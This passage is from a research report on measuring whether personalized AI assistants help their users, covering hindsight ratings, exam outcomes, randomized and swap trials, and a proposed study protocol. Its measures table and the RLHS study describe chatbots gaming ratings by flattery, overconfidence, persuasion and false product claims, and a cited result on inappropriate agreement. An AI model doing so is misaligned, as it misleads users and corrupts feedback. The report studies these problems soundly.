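More clicks won't show which of Dorota's preferences are good for her, but evidence from outside the chat might. Researchers could record which assistant she pays for, what she thinks of its answers after her exam, or how well she does in the exam. Three questions help to compare such measures:

- Does the measure depend on the user's say-so?
- Can a system raise it without helping the user?
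- Does it separate fit to this person from general quality?

The table answers the first two questions for four measures.

| Measure | Depends on the user's say-so? | How a system could raise it without helping |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the answer | Yes | Flatter the user, or sound surer than the facts allow |
| Choice with real stakes | Partly, but a careless answer costs the user something | Persuade the user, or make it costly to leave |
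| Rating after the consequences | Yes, but the user knows more | Hide bad consequences, or change what the user wants |
| Exam or task result | No | Prepare the user narrowly for the test |

Researchers can't answer the third question with these measures alone, because an assistant that is better for everybody will score higher on all four. To isolate personal fit, they also have to choose the right assistants to compare.

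### Choices with real stakes

Researchers could repeat the auction from *PRISM-X*, have participants bid with $10 of their study payment, and actually sell the subscriptions, so that an exaggerated bid would cost money. This would put more at stake than the choice between chatbots in Conlon and Schwardmann's study did.

People risk more when they act on an AI's advice about their own lives. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. Even among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had.

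Some versions of the model had access to the participant's demographic details, survey answers and answers to questions about the problem. People followed these versions' advice slightly more often than advice from versions without this information (77.7% against 73.6%). But people who got advice ended up with no better long-term well-being than people who had chatted about hobbies. Advice can be persuasive even when it is wrong, so the fact that people followed it doesn't show that it was good advice.

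Personalization further weakens payments and return visits as evidence that a product serves its users well. After a year, Dorota's assistant knows her course, her habits and her weak spots. She might keep paying for it just to avoid starting again elsewhere, even if a competitor would soon serve her better. Her choice would be more informative if she could transfer her history to the competitor.

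### Ratings after the consequences are known

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting ratings after the advice has had consequences. In ordinary RLHF, people rate advice before then, so their ratings depend on what they expect to happen, which the chatbot can influence. For example, if a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, the chatbot can earn a good rating by wrongly saying that a cheap model has it.

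Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation adds two steps before the rating. A simulated shopper first decides what to buy, and a language model then simulates the result, such as the shopper finding that the television has only 4K resolution. The evaluator, which is also a language model in the training runs, rates the advice after seeing this result. The simulation may contain errors, but the chatbot's claims don't affect it, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

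Liang and colleagues compared satisfaction with a measure of how well the purchase turned out. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Someone who pays $1,000 when the cheapest suitable television costs $800 scores 0.8.

They then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people. Each participant got a shopping requirement, asked one of the chatbots about three products whose features were hidden, and decided whether to buy one. Participants rated the chatbot, and buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone then rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the product.

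| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

One chatbot was much worse than the other, but the immediate ratings did not show it. Its users' purchase scores averaged below zero, so they would have done better by buying nothing. Their immediate ratings also had no significant correlation with these scores, whereas the other chatbot's ratings did. Ratings can therefore be useless for judging one system even if they are a fair guide to another, particularly if developers trained the first system to raise its ratings.

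The experiment was artificial because participants shopped for products they would never own, to meet requirements they hadn't chosen. Neither chatbot adapted to an individual, and an honest chatbot would have helped any shopper. The result therefore supports using later ratings to measure benefit, but doesn't show whether they measure personal fit.

Hindsight also helps only when people can see the consequences. A buyer can check a television's resolution, but many errors go unnoticed. Luck can mislead people too. If Dorota's assistant tells her to skip a topic and the topic doesn't come up, she may praise bad advice. Showing her how similar students fared with other assistants would help her judge the advice more fairly.

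### Exams and other measured outcomes

A student's score on an exam taken without AI doesn't depend on their opinion of the assistant. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a personalized sequence of practice with a fixed one in a field experiment with an AI tutor. Without extra teaching time, students with the personalized sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 56th percentile.

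The system personalized the sequence using students' behaviour on the platform. The gain seems to have come through greater engagement, so engagement went together with benefit here, unlike in the model of a feed that people can't stop reading. But the comparison with a fixed sequence doesn't isolate personal fit, because the system may have found a sequence that suits most students better. Giving some students a sequence tailored to a classmate would help settle this.

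*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) lists many experiments that used unassisted exams, including one with 839 high school students in Turkey, so the measure is practical. An exam that is too easy can still hide a difference between groups. In one experiment, the groups' scores on a closed-book exam differed by only 0.07 standard deviations, but both groups scored close to the maximum.

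Most studies are also too small and too short. The tutor paper cites a meta-analysis in which 31 of 44 studies of learning lasted eight weeks or less, and about 89% of comparisons had fewer than 100 students per group. A simple two-group trial needs about 700 students per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.15 standard deviations.

An exam also covers only part of what people want from an assistant. Many requests, such as help with a poem or a message to a friend, have no equivalent, and the best available evidence may be the person's own later opinion. The person's own writing is another possible standard, but it shows how they write, not what would help them.

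### Switching personalization on and off

Researchers can combine any of these measures with a randomized trial in which only some participants get personalization. Luettgau and colleagues ran such a trial, with partly encouraging results. At the follow-up, people whose AI had their personal information reported higher well-being than those whose AI did not. But comparison with the hobby group showed no sign that getting advice was better than having a pleasant chat, so the result is not straightforward evidence of benefit.

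*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested personalization with 992 participants, who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot had no personal information for one group, summaries of the earlier conversations for another, and a profile based on a long survey for the third.

Participants noticed the personalization, rating the two personalized versions 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations more personalized than the ordinary one. But they didn't find these versions more competent, feel closer to them, or report more or less regret. All three groups found their chatbot more useful over time, at about the same rate. Without the ordinary chatbot for comparison, researchers might have credited personalization with this improvement.

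The trial could have missed small benefits because Akbulut and colleagues designed it to detect effects of 0.30 standard deviations. The gain from personalized training in *PRISM-X* was about 0.07 standard deviations by a similar measure. Five days may also be too short for a memory to become useful.

Switching personalization on and off isn't enough to isolate personal fit, because it changes the prompt and the style of the answers as well as what the system knows about the person. After the first session, participants in both personalized groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than those in the ordinary group, even though the memory version had no memories yet. That version differed from the ordinary chatbot only in its instructions about how to personalize, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest these instructions may explain the result.

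For products that people already use, a randomized withdrawal trial would be more informative. Medical researchers use this design to find out whether patients still need a drug. Everyone takes the drug at first, and then a random half switch to a placebo. A developer could let personalization build up for several months and then turn it off for a random half of consenting users. By then, users would have the long histories that PRISM's participants lacked. But suddenly losing personalization would be disruptive, so researchers should ignore the first week or two, while people adjust.

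### The swap test

The most direct way to isolate personal fit is to have a person compare their own model with one fitted to someone else. If they like both equally, their own model's quality doesn't come from what it learned about them.

Researchers often test personalization only by comparing systems with and without personal information. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei et al., 2026) does this with automated judges and user profiles to isolate the contribution of personalization. But any profile adds text to the prompt, which might change the output even if the profile describes someone else. *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026) controls for this with a baseline that gets a persona based on another, randomly chosen user.

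A full swap test has three conditions: the person's own model, someone else's model and a pooled model. These invented average ratings show why it needs all three.

| Own model | Someone else's | Pooled | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 67 | 65 | The personalized method writes better answers for everyone |
| 67 | 63 | 65 | The model has learned individual tastes, and users benefit in their ratings |
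| 65 | 61 | 65 | The model has learned individual tastes, but a pooled model is just as good |

Comparing a person's own model only with a stranger's exaggerates the value of personalization, because the stranger's model may be worse than a pooled one. Suppose people's ideal answer lengths average 200 words, with a standard deviation of 50, and ratings fall with the square of the distance from the ideal. If a pooled model always writes 200 words, its average squared distance from people's ideals is 50², or 2,500. For a model fitted to a random stranger, the average is 5,000, because both people differ from the mean. The person's own model therefore beats the stranger's by twice as much as it beats the pooled one, so half the difference between the first two columns is a rough estimate of how much personal fit adds.

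The result also depends on which stranger's model is used for comparison. A model fitted to a retired engineer might do badly for Dorota simply because it learned from different topics. *Less Is Personal* (2026) uses several kinds of swap, from exchanging whole profiles to replacing single records with another user's records on similar content. Beating a random stranger's model shows that some information about the user helps, but beating the model of a classmate with the same questions is better evidence that the system has learned Dorota's taste.

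Passing a swap test doesn't show that the person benefits. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that inappropriate agreement rose when they used a user's own profile. When they used another user's profile, it rose by only 0.35 percentage points, which is compatible with no change. This harmful effect was therefore specific to the matching profile.

Swaps are easiest with methods that store preferences as numbers, such as P-DPO. If a method stores facts about the user instead, she would notice the swap as soon as the assistant asked about a daughter she doesn't have, and the swap could reveal another person's private information. With these methods, researchers could swap only style preferences, from people who have agreed to share them.

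### The paternalism objection

Judging an assistant by exam results can look paternalistic. If Dorota picks full solutions every Tuesday, a researcher who counts those solutions as failures seems to be deciding what is good for her. She might care more about sleep than about a few extra marks.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the assumption behind this objection, that serving people means satisfying their preferences. It argues that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and that preferences change with context and over time. Learning a reward function from preferences is reasonable for narrow tasks in which people know how to weigh one value against another. One of the paper's examples is maths homework, where a student can weigh correctness against verbosity. Dorota's dose calculation looks similar, but her real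 conflict is between finishing tonight and being ready in June, and she isn't asked about that when she chooses between two answers.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose holding general assistants to the standard of a good assistant, the details of which society would have to agree on. A good assistant recognizes that a person's values can take priority over an immediate request. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without claiming to know which option is best. By this standard, an assistant could tell Dorota what it has noticed and ask what she wants. It shouldn't secretly withhold solutions for her own good or simply optimize for her clicks.

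Another reply is to use Dorota's later, informed judgment as the standard. She would judge the assistant once she knows how the exam went and what the other assistant would have offered. If she still says the extra sleep was worth the lost marks, researchers should count that in the assistant's favour.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider informed preferences only a partial solution, one that works when people change their minds because they have learned something. But when people's values change, the later view isn't necessarily better informed than the earlier one, and they may just have adapted to an addictive or oppressive environment.

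AI systems could cause such changes. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a trial in which talking to ChatGPT every day for 28 days shifted people's preferences about whom to talk to about personal issues, even when they hadn't chosen AI support. In Akbulut and colleagues' trial, participants became more accepting of seeking care and friendship from chatbots, though the trial had no comparison group without AI. If an assistant makes people like assistants more, they will rate it higher in hindsight whether or not it helped them.

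Users could set their own goals and choose a measure of success before they start using an assistant. If Dorota writes in February that she wants to pass the exam without help, her result in June is evidence of how well she did by her own standard. Researchers could also have people who used different assistants judge the same answers. If the groups disagree, using the assistants has probably changed how people judge.

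A developer who measures what benefits users also doesn't have to impose it on them. If hints lead to better exam results in a trial, the developer can tell Dorota and let her choose.

### A proposed validation protocol

The protocol below is this report's own proposal. It uses nursing students preparing for a dose-calculation exam, but it would suit other tasks with a measurable result.

1. Before the study, students write down their goals and choose a measure of success. They also answer concrete questions, such as how long answers should be. The researchers publish their planned analysis.
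2. For four weeks, students compare pairs of answers to their own questions. Between 5% and 8% of the pairs return at least several days later, with the answers in a new order, so that the researchers can compare test-retest agreement with agreement between students.
3. The researchers train a pooled model and a personalized one on the same comparisons. Both have the same architecture, the same amount of tuning and the same limits on answer length.
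4. Each student in a rating study has eight conversations with their own model, eight with the pooled model and eight with a model fitted to a classmate who asks about similar topics. The order is random, and students rate each conversation from 0 to 100 without knowing which model they used.
5. In a longer trial, the researchers randomly assign each student to one of the three models until the exam, which students take without AI. After getting their results, students rate a shared set of answers from all three models and bid real money for a subscription.

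The fourth step should be able to detect a gain of 1.5 points over the pooled model, about the size of the gain in *PRISM-X*. For an 80% chance of detecting a gain of $\Delta$ points at the usual 5% significance level, the number of students is roughly

$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\Delta^2}\left(\frac{2\sigma^2}{m} + \tau^2\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of conversations each student has with each model, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one student's ratings from conversation to conversation. *PRISM-X* gives 21.8 for $\sigma$. The standard deviation of the true gain across students, $\tau$, is unknown, and the calculation assumes it is 5 points.

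| Conversations with each model | Students needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3,400 |
| 4 | 915 |
| 8 | 500 |
| 16 | 295 |

With eight conversations per model, the study needs about 500 students, or 625 recruits if a fifth drop out. If $\sigma$ were 25 instead of 21.8, it would need about 630 students before allowing for dropouts. By the same formula, *PRISM-X*, with 530 people and four conversations per model, had a little under a 60% chance of detecting a 1.5-point gain.

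The longer trial needs more students, because each student takes the exam after using only one model. Detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, the size of the AI tutor's effect, requires about 700 students in each of the three groups, or 2,100 in total. These can include the 500 students in the rating study, provided they finish that study before the longer trial begins.

The case for the personalized model would be strong if students rated their own model above the pooled model and the classmate's, and also did better in the exam with it. If they preferred their own model but did worse in the exam, the reward model would have learned a real preference that conflicts with the students' goal. The developer should then show students both results before asking which assistant they want to keep.
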